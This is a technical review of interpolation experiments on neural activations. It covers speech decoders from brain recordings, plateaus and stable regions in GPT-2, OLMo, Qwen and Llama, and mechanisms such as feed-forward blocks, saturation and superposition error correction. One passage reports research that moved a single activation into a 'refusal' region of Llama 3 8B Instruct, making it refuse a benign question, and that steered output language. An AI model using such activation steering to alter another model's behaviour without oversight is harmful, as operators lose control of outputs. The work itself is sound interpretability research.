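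A near-linear curve at this site is therefore evidence against one large switch at the same α in every recording. But with endpoints of 0.177 and 0.954, the curve could still result from jumps of about 0.19 between tested values of α, or from larger jumps at different values of α in different sentences.

The channel experiments suggest a less even response. The correlation is 0.177 with no channel groups taken from the spoken run, averages 0.57 with one and 0.94 with three, and reaches 0.954 with all four. If each group contains 16 channels, the first quarter of the channels adds about 0.39 and the last quarter about 0.02, so the score is nearly flat at the spoken end. Swapping whole channels takes a different route between the endpoints than mixing all of them does, which may be why the interpolation curves look straighter. So this decoder's response to a partial change can depend heavily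 on how one makes the change.

A linear network wouldn't produce an exactly straight correlation curve, either. By the formula above, a blend halfway between the conditions that score 0.177 and 0.954 would score 0.730 if c were 0.2, whereas a straight line would give 0.566. The fair comparison for the observed curve is the score of the blended outputs, which a researcher can compute by averaging the two ordinary spectrograms in the right proportions, without running the network again. Any difference between the two curves comes from the recurrent layers.

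Correlation is also limited as a read-out because an output can correlate with the target without identifying the sentence. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma tested for this by ranking the correct sentence among all candidates. A linear decoder trained on mimed speech and tested on imagined speech reproduced the loudness contour better than chance, but it ranked the correct sentence no better than chance. A mixture could likewise still correlate fairly well with the target while losing the content of the sentence. Measuring how the rank of the correct sentence changes with α would reveal this.

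### Is mimed speech in the middle?

Mimed speech ranks last on every measure of normal decoding, including two for pitch. It ranks in the middle only in the replacement runs, where it scores 0.534 and the other two conditions score 0.177 and 0.954. That middle score doesn't show that mimed activations lie between imagined and spoken ones. Interpolating from imagined to spoken speech uses no mimed recordings, and three activations can have scores in any order even if they form a triangle, with none lying between the other two.

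Better evidence comes from Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma, who trained a separate linear decoder on the brain signals for each mode of speech and tested it on the others. The decoder trained on mimed speech did about equally well on mimed and spoken signals and worse on imagined ones. The decoder trained on imagined speech did best on spoken signals and about equally well on the other two. The researchers suggest that imagined speech involves planning, mimed speech adds movement, and speaking aloud also adds hearing oneself.

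In this account, mimed speech is intermediate because it shares components with both neighbors, not because it has an intermediate amount of one property. If p, m and h are the contributions of planning, movement and hearing, the signals are p for imagined speech, p + m for mimed speech and p + m + h for spoken speech. Mimed speech lies on the straight line between the other two only if m and h point in the same direction. If m and h are perpendicular and equally long, its distance from that line is half the line's length. The three modes would form an orderly series even if planning, movement and hearing were each either present or absent.

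The pattern was also less regular in a nonlinear decoder of the kind Maghsoudi and Mishra used. When trained on imagined speech, it did about equally well on spoken and imagined signals and somewhat worse on mimed ones. All these results come from the same participant and recordings, so they aren't an independent replication.

The September paper by Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta raises a more direct difficulty for the idea of a continuum. For each receiving mode, they found the neurons that helped most with each of the two possible donor modes, then compared the two sets. If the modes were different amounts of a single quantity, the sets should largely overlap. They overlapped five to eight times as much as chance predicts at the recurrent site, but no more than chance predicts at the convolutional site, where interpolation had looked most linear.

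Neither result is decisive. The effects of single neurons were tiny, so noise may have scrambled the rankings at the convolutional site. The overlap at the recurrent site may arise partly because units with large weights in the final linear layer will affect the output most, whichever mode the donor activations come from. The chance level was based on randomly drawn sets of neurons, so it doesn't account for this.

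### Similar experiments on other speech models

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, moved activations in the last layer of WavLM, a speech model trained on unlabeled recordings, along directions that correspond to features of speech sounds. The voicing direction, for example, separates "b" and "d" from "p" and "t". The researchers added multiples of such a direction, from −5 to 5, and turned the result back into sound with a second network. Acoustic measurements changed steadily, though not always linearly, and some leveled off, as when a sound was already fully voiced.

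These measurements track the property itself, so they suit the question better than a correlation with a target does. But no layer of WavLM comes after the site, so the curve depends entirely on the second network, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behavior may be specific to that network. They also drew one random multiple for each altered utterance, so their plots pool many sounds. Their spectrograms of single sounds at seven multiples are more persuasive on this point. In one, voicing starts progressively earlier as the multiple grows.

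An internal state halfway between two conditions does not necessarily correspond to speech halfway between them. In *SEmoEdit*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shifted the emotion of speech by adding a fraction α of the difference between a speech generator's internal states for two emotions. They used the same five values of α as Maghsoudi and Mishra. The intermediate states contained acoustic patterns from both emotions, and converting them directly into sound could produce audible noise. To get clean speech, they searched 10,000 recordings for one whose emotion matched the intermediate state and edited the original towards that recording. They measured success by whether the emotion moved towards the target without reversing. A sudden switch between emotions would also pass that test, just as a sudden switch would fit the word "monotonic" in Maghsoudi and Mishra's results.

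In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a random direction as a control, which the brain-decoder study did not do. They found directions for vocal styles such as "tired" or "polite" in GLM-4-Voice, a spoken-dialogue model, and identified which of 80 styles an activation came from with 9.5 percent accuracy, against 1.25 percent by chance. When they used these directions to change the model's speech, an automated judge preferred the result to that of a random direction in 51.5 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Testing a random change of equal size in the brain decoder would help show how much of the curve is related to speech mode.

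### What would settle it

Maghsoudi and Mishra's results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. In the decoder they tested, activations from spoken sentences lead to much better output than activations from imagined ones. At the convolutional site, the average score rises without a conspicuous jump when the interpolation is sampled at intervals of 0.25. These results don't establish whether the decoder represents spoken, mimed and imagined speech as a continuum.

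The first rerun should score all three modes without interpolation, using the same decoder and recordings as the interpolation experiment, so that the scores at α = 0 and α = 1 are known. If that decoder was trained only on spoken speech, the experiment needs repeating with one trained on all three modes. Both recordings of a sentence should be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, the decoder may recognize a sentence from training and reproduce its memorized sound.

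The next step is to interpolate at the convolutional site on a finer grid and plot a separate curve for each sentence alongside the blended-output curve. The same runs can save the state of each of the three recurrent layers at every time step. Even spacing between neighboring mixtures through all three layers would be good evidence for the graded account. If the mixtures instead bunch together near the endpoints, especially towards the end of the sentence, the smooth average has hidden an abrupt switch. The saved activations would also show how far mimed speech lies from the line between spoken and imagined speech.

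Real intermediate inputs would also help. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* covers mimed, whispered and overt speech, and loudness varies by degree within both whispered and overt speech. Recordings from soft to loud would give a continuous series to compare with the path from mimed to spoken.

The work also needs more participants. One option is the four-person dataset recorded by Kunz and colleagues, which covers seven short words and three ways of imagining them. Its electrodes, participants and task all differ from VocalMind's, so a continuum found in both datasets would be unlikely to be specific to one person's recordings.

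## An abrupt result examined: switching between prompts in language models

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space of a trained language model contains "stable regions", where the output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries. This claim has held up in newer models. They also suggest that the regions match differences in meaning, but this is much less certain because their experiments don't separate a prompt's meaning from its last token or from the word likely to come next.

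### Plateaus in GPT-2

A theory about noise in language models motivated the experiments. Many researchers think that these models represent more features (such as "this text is in French") than an activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature adds a little noise to the others. Later layers would have to remove most of that noise to compute with the features.

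In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tested two predictions of this theory on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. First, small random changes to a real activation should have little effect. Second, a push towards another real activation should take effect sooner than a random push, because it changes a few hundred features substantially instead of thousands slightly. They ran ten-token passages of web text through the model and altered the activation at the last position after the first layer.

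Both predictions seemed to hold. Real activations had the plateau of about 40 degrees that random ones lacked, and pushes towards real activations took effect earlier than pushes towards random ones.

The plateau alone doesn't prove that the model corrects noise, because any model that predicts text well must respond similarly to activations that differ only in unimportant details, whether or not it uses superposition. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* also raises the possibility that the later layers push stray activations back towards the curved surface on which real ones lie.

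### A flaw in the baseline

Within two months, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) questioned the second result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They pointed out that a push from A towards B follows the direction B − A, so it removes A while adding B. They compared such pushes with pushes along C − D, where C and D are two other activations. They applied both kinds of push in the middle of GPT-2 small, at every position in about two million tokens of text, and averaged the KL divergence.

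Directions that subtracted A changed the output more than directions that did not. When the direction included A, real targets still had a larger effect than random ones, as in the original experiment. With C − D, it made almost no difference whether C and D were real or random. Heimersheim then added a note to the July post saying the baseline might largely explain the second result. This explanation is incomplete because both original directions subtract A. The subtraction would have to combine differently with a real target than with a random one, and Lee and Heimersheim leave open how.

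Their criticism matters for interpolation but doesn't affect the plateau around real activations. The mixture (1 − α)A + αB always loses A at the same rate as it gains B, so a jump in the output might come from losing A or from gaining B. A useful control is to start at A and move the same distance along C − D. If the output jumps just as early and sharply, the jump has more to do with disturbing A than with approaching B.

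### From one prompt to another

Instead of pushing activations in random directions, Janiak and colleagues interpolated all the way from one prompt's activations to another's. They wrote three pairs of prompts they considered dissimilar and three they considered similar. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the last token. In one dissimilar pair, "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he" is followed by either "was" or "had". The model's most likely next word is "late" after "was" and "been" after "had". In one similar pair, a hiker reaches a peak and admires either "the breathtaking" or "the spectacular", and the prompt ends before the noun.

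In Qwen2-0.5B, the distance between final activations followed a nearly straight line for the similar pairs, but for the dissimilar pairs it had two plateaus with a jump between them.

The larger experiment used the 1,000 unrelated pairs from English books and five models: OLMo-1B and 7B, and Qwen2-0.5B, 1.5B and 7B. The sharpening during training leveled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B, and after training, larger models had sharper curves than smaller ones.

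The median of the maximum slopes also rose with both model size and training. This median doesn't depend on where the jumps fall, so individual pairs did switch more sharply. But it could have risen either because existing boundaries became narrower or because more pairs had a boundary between them. The two-dimensional slices suggest both, since some regions in OLMo-7B seem to split during training.

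Not every pair switched sharply. The maximum slopes in Qwen2-0.5B had a long right tail, with values above 10 for the sharpest pairs and below 1.2 for the pairs with the straightest curves. For an S-shaped logistic curve, a maximum slope of 10 means the output goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total change within about 11 percent of the path.

Depth could explain part of the effect of size. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, so interpolation after the first layer leaves 15 layers to sharpen the curve in one model and 31 in the other. Shinkle and Heimersheim later found in GPT-2 Large that plateaus become more pronounced as the number of layers between the site and the read-out increases. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B are a better comparison because both have 28 layers.

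### Do the regions match meanings?

The straight curves for similar prompts are the main evidence that regions match meanings. Janiak and colleagues infer from a straight curve that both prompts lie in the same region. However, similar prompts may have activations that are close together, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance.

The logistic function, which turns logit differences into probabilities, shows a clear step between −10 and 10 but is nearly straight between −2 and 2, even though both ranges cross the same boundary at 0. A nearly straight curve therefore doesn't show that two prompts share a region. To judge that, one also needs to know how far apart the two activations are and how much the output changes in total.

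Janiak and colleagues cite the 1,000 pairs of book passages as further, quantitative evidence that the regions reflect meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different ones. But their own examples suggest that the regions don't reflect meaning. One of the straightest curves comes from a pair of passages ending in "struck up 'Jockey to the" and "big furniture barely paid the", which have only the word "the" in common.

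The choice of site probably explains this. After only one layer, an activation still depends heavily on its own token and contains little information about the rest of the prompt, so two activations for "the" are likely to be close together whatever the passages are about. On this evidence, the regions at this site could correspond to the last token just as well as to the meaning.

A third possibility is that the regions reflect next-token predictions. "Breathtaking" and "spectacular" mean nearly the same thing, but they also lead to nearly the same next words. Janiak and colleagues made this confound worse by measuring the final activation at the last position, which the model converts directly into scores for the next token. Regions defined by this activation will match predictions almost automatically.

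The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, the regions correspond to differences in prediction at least as closely as to differences in meaning.

Better pairs of prompts could separate these explanations. "The shop on the corner sells olive" and "The shop on the corner sells motor" mean different things, but both probably continue with "oil". "He handed her a" and "He handed her an" mean the same thing, but few words can follow both. If regions match predictions, the path from "olive" to "motor" should be fairly straight and the path from "a" to "an" should have a step, and if they match meanings, the reverse should hold. The two activations would need to be about equally far apart in every pair. Reading out from the middle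 layers would make the measurement less closely tied to the next token.

The matching jump in the logit difference rules out an artifact of converting logits to probabilities, but it does not independently confirm the boundaries. Apart from a normalization step, the logits are a linear function of the final activation, so a jump in the activation will usually appear in the logits too.

### Stable regions and polytopes

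An older way of dividing up activation space comes from networks whose neurons have a hard threshold. Such a neuron outputs zero below the threshold, and above it the output rises linearly with the input. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is linear. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe activation space as a collection of polytopes, flat-sided regions within which the same neurons are active.

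A polytope and a stable region have different definitions. Within a polytope the output changes at a constant rate, which may be high, while within a stable region it hardly changes at all. Two neurons are enough to show the difference. The function

10 × [max(0, α − 0.45) − max(0, α − 0.55)]

is 0 up to α = 0.45, rises in a straight line to 1 at α = 0.55 and then stays there. It has three linear pieces, two of which are plateaus and one of which is the boundary. In a large network, each plateau may contain thousands of pieces that all happen to be nearly flat.

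Janiak and colleagues looked for this in Qwen2-0.5B. In each feed-forward block, gates control how much of a signal passes through. The gates are smooth, so the model has no exact polytopes, but a gate that changes sign is roughly like a neuron that switches on or off. The researchers counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer had opposite signs at α = 0 and α = 1. They typically found hundreds or thousands, although the response curves seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions.

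The true number of polytope boundaries must be higher, because this count omits the other layers and any gate that changes sign and then changes back. The last layer is also an odd place to count, because the earlier layers have already separated the two prompts by then. The count therefore mostly reflects how different their final states are, and doesn't show where along the path the gates changed.

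Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many neurons switched at each step of the interpolation in GPT-2 Large, then divided that count by the distance the activation had moved. In most layers, this density of switches rose moderately at the boundary between plateaus, but it did not rise for a pair of prompts with a nearly straight curve. So polytope boundaries seem to be more densely packed at the boundary between stable regions.

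This fits with the proposal by Black and colleagues to treat groups of neighboring polytopes as the meaningful unit, since crossing one boundary changes only one neuron and usually makes little difference. They also predicted that polytope boundaries would be denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. This was true in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. Large stable regions are therefore compatible with the polytope view, and they are easier to work with than individual polytopes because there are far fewer of them.

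### Building activations from features

If an activation is just a sum of features, we should be able to make a realistic one by adding features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and hoped that these directions corresponded to the model's features.

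The researchers made two kinds of synthetic activation. For the first, they replaced each feature of a real activation with another that is active about as often. For the second, they also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others. They then moved 1,000 real activations in GPT-2 small towards each kind of target and recorded where the final activation changed fastest.

| Target | Distance moved at the steepest point | Share of the path to the target |
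|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Synthetic, with matching angles | 21.7 | 56% |
| Synthetic, without matching angles | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 65% |

The two columns come from separate runs, one with steps of fixed length and one with steps of a fixed share of the path. Measured by distance, synthetic activations with matching angles give results much closer to those of real activations than the other synthetic activations do. Measured by share of the path, the two synthetic kinds give almost the same results, because those without matching angles lie farther from the starting activation. All these pushes also subtract the starting activation, so the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified also applies to the gap between real and random targets.

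In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from the synthetic activations and pushed them towards random targets. Real activations had clearly longer plateaus than either synthetic kind. Synthetic activations with matching angles had plateaus about as long as those of random activations, and those without had shorter ones. Synthetic activations can therefore behave like real ones as targets without having plateaus of their own. In an interpolation between artificial endpoints, such as a real activation with one feature added, a smooth curve might result from the artificial endpoint and not from the conditions.

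### How flat the plateaus are

Giglemiani and colleagues also found that the plateaus slope. On the way to a real activation, the distance between final activations rose at a steady rate for about the first 30 percent of the path, then accelerated. This suggests a stretched continuum rather than a collapse into two clusters, because mixtures on the same side of the boundary still produce different final activations.

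The KL divergence hides this slope because its curve always starts flat. When Giglemiani and colleagues changed the activation in even steps just before the model converts it into scores, where no later layers could create a plateau, the divergence still looked like a step. The steep rise in the distance between final activations does not have this problem.

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a student's thesis proposal (Nonaka, 2026), defines a plateau as the connected set of activations around A whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of A's output. By this definition, every continuous network has plateaus, even an untrained one. The interesting result is that the plateaus in trained models take up so much of the path and end so abruptly.

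In GPT-2 small, activations at this site have a typical length of about 56, and the targets were about 40 away on average. Two vectors of length 56 that are 40 apart form an angle of about 42 degrees. So a random push can turn an activation nearly as far as the typical angle between two prompts before the output changes much.

The same 42-degree angle is too small for uneven turning along the straight path to explain the jump in this model. A quarter of the way along, the read-out would be 0.24 instead of 0.25. The corresponding angle in OLMo and Qwen2 could be larger and would need to be measured.

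### Newer and larger models

Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the prompt-to-prompt test in GPT-2 Large in 2025. They found a sharp boundary between some pairs of prompts and a nearly straight curve between others. They rotated the activation's direction along an arc and changed its length evenly, so uneven turning did not cause the boundaries. They traced the effect mainly to the feed-forward blocks.

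Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. This weakens the case that Gemma is an exception but doesn't rule it out, because these experiments pushed activations in chosen directions instead of interpolating between two prompts. Activation lengths also vary more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, which could affect a straight path between prompts more than a rotation at constant length.

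The same experiments provide some evidence that boundaries are related to meaning. The researchers built directions from matched sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared pushes along one direction with pushes divided between two, and summarized the comparison in an exponent p. If only the total size of the push matters, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, p is 2. A higher value means the model is more sensitive to single directions than to blends of them.

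The average exponent in Gemma-2-9B was 2.42 for the meaningful directions and 2.05 for directions from randomly paired activations. An exponent of 2.42 means that a push split evenly between two directions has to be about 6 percent larger than a push along one direction to leave the plateau. The effect was consistent across all six models, but it is far too small to imply a separate region for every concept.

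Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2024 interpolation experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. They moved around circles centered on the origin that pass through the directions of two activations, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. This speed stays low within a stable region and peaks at a boundary.

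There was usually a peak between two unrelated real activations, but usually none between two synthetic activations with similar statistics, even though each synthetic activation lay in a low-speed stretch. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher peak than a randomly chosen synthetic pair. The original prompt-to-prompt experiments lacked this control, which shows that the boundaries are not a feature of every path through activation space.

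Finlayson and colleagues also found boundaries that coincide with differences in behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different low-speed regions along a "refusal" direction. When the researchers moved the activation of only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal region, the model refused, and the activations for the following tokens stayed in that region. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text also fell into three separate regions in Llama, the largest for English.

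To check whether the boundaries matter for the output, they steered Llama from English to Chinese in two ways. The first method used a fixed steering strength, tuned in advance. The second adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighboring region. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, 74.8 percent of top predictions were Chinese with the first method and 77.9 percent with the second. The share that were clearly not Chinese fell from 8.2 percent with the first method to 6.6 percent with the second. The gains on Wikipedia text were smaller.

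The improvements are modest, and some may come from adapting the strength to each token. A comparison with an adaptive method that ignores the regions would show whether they do. Even so, the regions can be used to predict how far to push, so they are not just a visual pattern in a plot. The refusal and language experiments are also better evidence than the hand-picked prompts of 2024 that the regions are linked to meaning, although in both cases the regions differ in what the model is about to write as well as in what the text is about.

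Researchers have extended the finding to several model families and to about nine billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. There is also a gap in the evidence for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for these activations, which may lie along a continuous surface. Many comparisons between conditions are of this kind, since two versions of a prompt often end in the same token. The same-token pairs in Qwen2-0.5B gave almost straight curves, but those activations came from just after the first layer, before the model had done much with the context. Interpolating between same-token activations at a middle layer would be more informative.

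## Finding which parts of the network make the change abrupt

A sharp boundary could come from one layer that sorts activations into two groups, or from many layers that each sharpen the change a little. Shinkle and Heimersheim investigated this in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and compared a pair that had a sharp boundary with one whose curve was nearly straight. Their procedure only requires recording and replacing activations, so it should work on most networks.

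### Moving the site and the read-out

They first mixed activations early in the model and plotted the relative distance at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the boundary between them. If a single layer were responsible for the abrupt change, the curve would have been straight before that layer and stepped after it.

Next, they kept the measurement at the last layer and varied the layer where they mixed the activations. The earlier they mixed them, the sharper the boundary was. Neither experiment is conclusive alone, because each changes two things. Measuring at a later layer adds layers after the mixing site, but it also brings in a different part of the model. Moving the site changes how many layers follow it, but it also changes the endpoints, since activations recorded at layer 20 have already been through most of the model's early processing.

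They therefore moved the site and the read-out together, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. A larger gap gave a sharper boundary. For a given gap, early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones. But plateaus appeared even when both the site and the read-out were late in the model, so all the layers seem to contribute.

Whether an activation lies on a plateau depends on both the activation and the layers after it. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) accordingly defines a "basin" as a set of internal states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers. Interpolating between the same two prompts can produce a step when 30 layers remain and a ramp when only two remain, so a claim about plateaus should name both the interpolation site and the read-out layer.

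### Freezing attention or the feed-forward blocks

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which component makes the change abrupt by freezing the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) separately. They averaged each attention block's output over all the mixtures from α = 0 to α = 1, then repeated the interpolation with every attention output held at its average, so that attention no longer varied with α. The curve barely changed. When they froze the MLPs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

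The second result would be weak evidence without the first. Feed-forward blocks normally enlarge the differences between mixtures, so when they are frozen, attention in later layers receives smaller differences, which tend to give straighter curves. But the plateaus survived with attention frozen, so the feed-forward blocks can produce them without changes in attention.

A frozen run no longer matches the ordinary run at α = 0 or α = 1, so anyone repeating this should recompute the endpoints and, ideally, report how far apart the new ones are. In a network without attention, the same method can test other components. In the brain-signal decoder, for example, one could hold each recurrent layer's gates at their averages.

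Freezing a single layer is harder to interpret because the next layer may compensate for it, in which case the output may hardly change even though the frozen layer normally matters. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of the seven model families tested. Freezing blocks of several layers reduces this problem.

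### When attention might matter

Attention could still produce plateaus with other prompts. It uses the softmax function to turn the tokens' scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their scores go from 8 and 0 at one endpoint to 0 and 8 at the other. The weight on the second token is then 0.02 at α = 0.25, 0.50 at α = 0.5 and 0.98 at α = 0.75, although the scores change at a constant rate.

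Shinkle demonstrated this in a comment on the experiments by mixing two activations chosen to attend to different tokens, which gave attention outputs with clear plateaus. Shinkle also pointed out a second source of curvature. When a token attends to itself, its score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the mixture, so the score doesn't change linearly with α.

Short prompts such as "The house was big" contain few tokens for attention to select from. A better test would use prompts in which the last token determines which of two earlier names the model should copy. The freezing experiment also covers only one model, released in 2019, and a few pairs of prompts.

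Experiments on newer models haven't settled the question. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers, but in some of their experiments on Llama, OLMo and Qwen, they isolated those layers by removing the preceding text. Attention then had almost no context to use, so these experiments provide little evidence about its role in longer texts.

### The role of normalization

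LayerNorm could also sharpen a boundary, because the same change in an activation alters LayerNorm's output more when the activation is short. If an activation's length falls by 20 percent, a perpendicular change of fixed size shifts its direction by about 25 percent more. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations became shorter around the boundary, even though they had changed the length evenly at the site where they intervened.

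Repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation gave almost identical curves, so plateaus don't require LayerNorm. LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the ordinary model, because the altered version started from a model trained with LayerNorm, and the extra training that restored its performance may have caused the feed-forward blocks to produce the same effect. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a cleaner test.

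### Measuring sensitivity with the Jacobian

The Jacobian describes how strongly a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. It is a table J whose entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes with input j. A small input change δ therefore changes the output by about Jδ. To summarize the table in one number, Shinkle and Heimersheim used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

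They computed this number for the feed-forward blocks at each step of the path. It peaked at the boundary, where neighboring mixtures also moved apart fastest and neurons switched on or off more often.

The Frobenius norm includes stretching in directions the path doesn't take. Suppose a layer multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 10. Its Frobenius norm is about 10, but a path along the first coordinate isn't stretched at all. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring the response along the path instead, which is |Jv| for a step of length 1 in direction v.

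The peak also became narrower in deeper layers. Earlier layers have already moved most mixtures away from the boundary, so only a few values of α still put the mixture where a deeper layer is sensitive. The narrower peak therefore doesn't show that deeper layers have sharper thresholds.

### How mild layers add up to a step

The Jacobian of several layers in a row is the product of their individual Jacobians, so modest differences in sensitivity can multiply into large ones. Let x be the position of an activation between the two endpoints, and suppose that every layer applies the same function:

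f(x) = x^1.2 / [x^1.2 + (1 − x)^1.2].

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves each remaining point towards its nearer endpoint by at most about 0.04. Applying it n times gives the same formula with 1.2ⁿ in place of 1.2.

| Number of layers | Position of α = 0.25 | Position of α = 0.4 | Maximum slope | 10–90 percent width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
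| 5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38 | 0.03 |

Each layer's curve is barely steeper than a straight line, so no single layer looks categorical. Yet after 20 layers nearly all mixtures sit at one endpoint or the other, which is the pattern that attracting clusters produce. The question of which layer makes the representation categorical may therefore have no good answer.

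The example also reproduces the narrowing peak. Both the first and tenth layers have a slope of 1.2 at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.25 the slope is 1.07 in the first layer and 0.39 in the tenth. The tenth layer seems much more selective even though all the layers are identical.

A transformer differs from this example because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If a feed-forward block gives the same output for two slightly different mixtures, the residual stream still carries their difference to the next layer. Plateaus can still form if the layers stretch the middle of the path. If each layer stretches the middle tenth by 30 percent and leaves the rest alone, the middle tenth makes up 60 percent of the total length after 10 layers and 95 percent after 20. A plot of relative distance would then show two plateaus, even though no mixtures had moved closer together.

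A network can make a plateau either by pulling activations together near the endpoints or by pushing them apart in the middle. To distinguish the two, one can measure the distance between neighboring mixtures at each layer and divide it by the length of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer. Relative distance and the Frobenius norm can't make this distinction. Finlayson and colleagues compare how fast different parts of a path stretch, which also doesn't establish that the slow parts shrink.

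### Is it just saturation?

The simplest explanation for plateaus is that nonlinear units saturate, meaning their output stops changing once their input is far enough past a threshold. For example, a unit in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks outputs almost nothing when its input is strongly negative, so changing the input within that range has almost no effect.

Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in their untrained networks, which suggests that saturation alone doesn't produce plateaus. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training can also make weights larger, which pushes units further into their flat range. A better control would shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which would preserve their sizes but destroy what the network had learned.

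Comparing different activations in the same trained network gives stronger evidence. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations but not random ones, and Finlayson and colleagues found boundaries between real activations that were usually missing between synthetic ones. Saturation is probably part of how networks produce plateaus, but it doesn't by itself explain why training puts them around real activations.

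### Suppressing noise between features

The change may be abrupt because networks need to remove the noise that superposition creates when features outnumber dimensions. An absent feature may register as 0.05 instead of 0, for example, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) explains that such errors can grow exponentially with depth when later layers compute with them.

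Hänni and colleagues prove that a single feed-forward layer can reduce the errors if they start small enough. A network with d dimensions can work with roughly d^1.5 features at each stage by alternating such layers with layers that compute new features. That would be about 32,000 features for 1,000 dimensions, although the result leaves out logarithmic factors and holds only if few features are active at once.

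The correction is possible because the features in their model are either present or absent, so a value of 0.05 must mean "absent". Rounding values this way is an S-shaped map like the one in the table, and it would also produce plateaus during interpolation. A feature present only in B has strength α in the mixture, so the network would round it down near A and up near B. A feature that comes in degrees, such as loudness, can't be rounded without losing information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have many such features, and they call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction.

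A more specific prediction is that networks should respond more to real feature directions than to blends of them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests this by measuring an exponent p, where a value above 2 indicates the predicted pattern. Besides directions built from matched sentences, the researchers tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, for which p averaged 2.28, and directions chosen for their large effect on later layers, for which it averaged 2.21. As a control, they used the directions in which activations vary most, for which p averaged 2.03.

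They also tested the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its features, of which there are 4 to 16 times as many as neurons. The true features of this network are known, and p was between 3 and 3.4 when the tested directions matched them, but between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. The modest values of p in language models could therefore mean that researchers have found the features only approximately.

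But a high exponent could have causes other than noise suppression. A network that has learned separate boundaries for gender and for language would respond more to a push along either direction than to a blend, even if it had plenty of dimensions and no noise to remove. The researchers also report, from preliminary experiments, that searching for directions with a high p finds some that don't behave like features.

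### Stretching the space near decision boundaries

The change may also be abrupt because training stretches the space around category boundaries, as the argument from Fisher information predicts. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured this stretching with the magnification factor √det(JᵀJ), the amount by which a network multiplies the volume of a tiny patch of inputs. If a network doubles one coordinate and triples another, the factor is 6.

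Researchers trained a network with one hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits, then blended the pixels of a 7 and a 6. Along this path, they measured magnification, which is how much the network expands the space around an input. Before training, magnification varied without a clear pattern. After training, it was largest near the middle, where the network's answer changed. A deeper network trained on photographs showed the same pattern, and the difference in magnification between the boundary and the endpoints grew with depth, much as plateaus sharpen in GPT-2 Large. Space also expanded around boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class.

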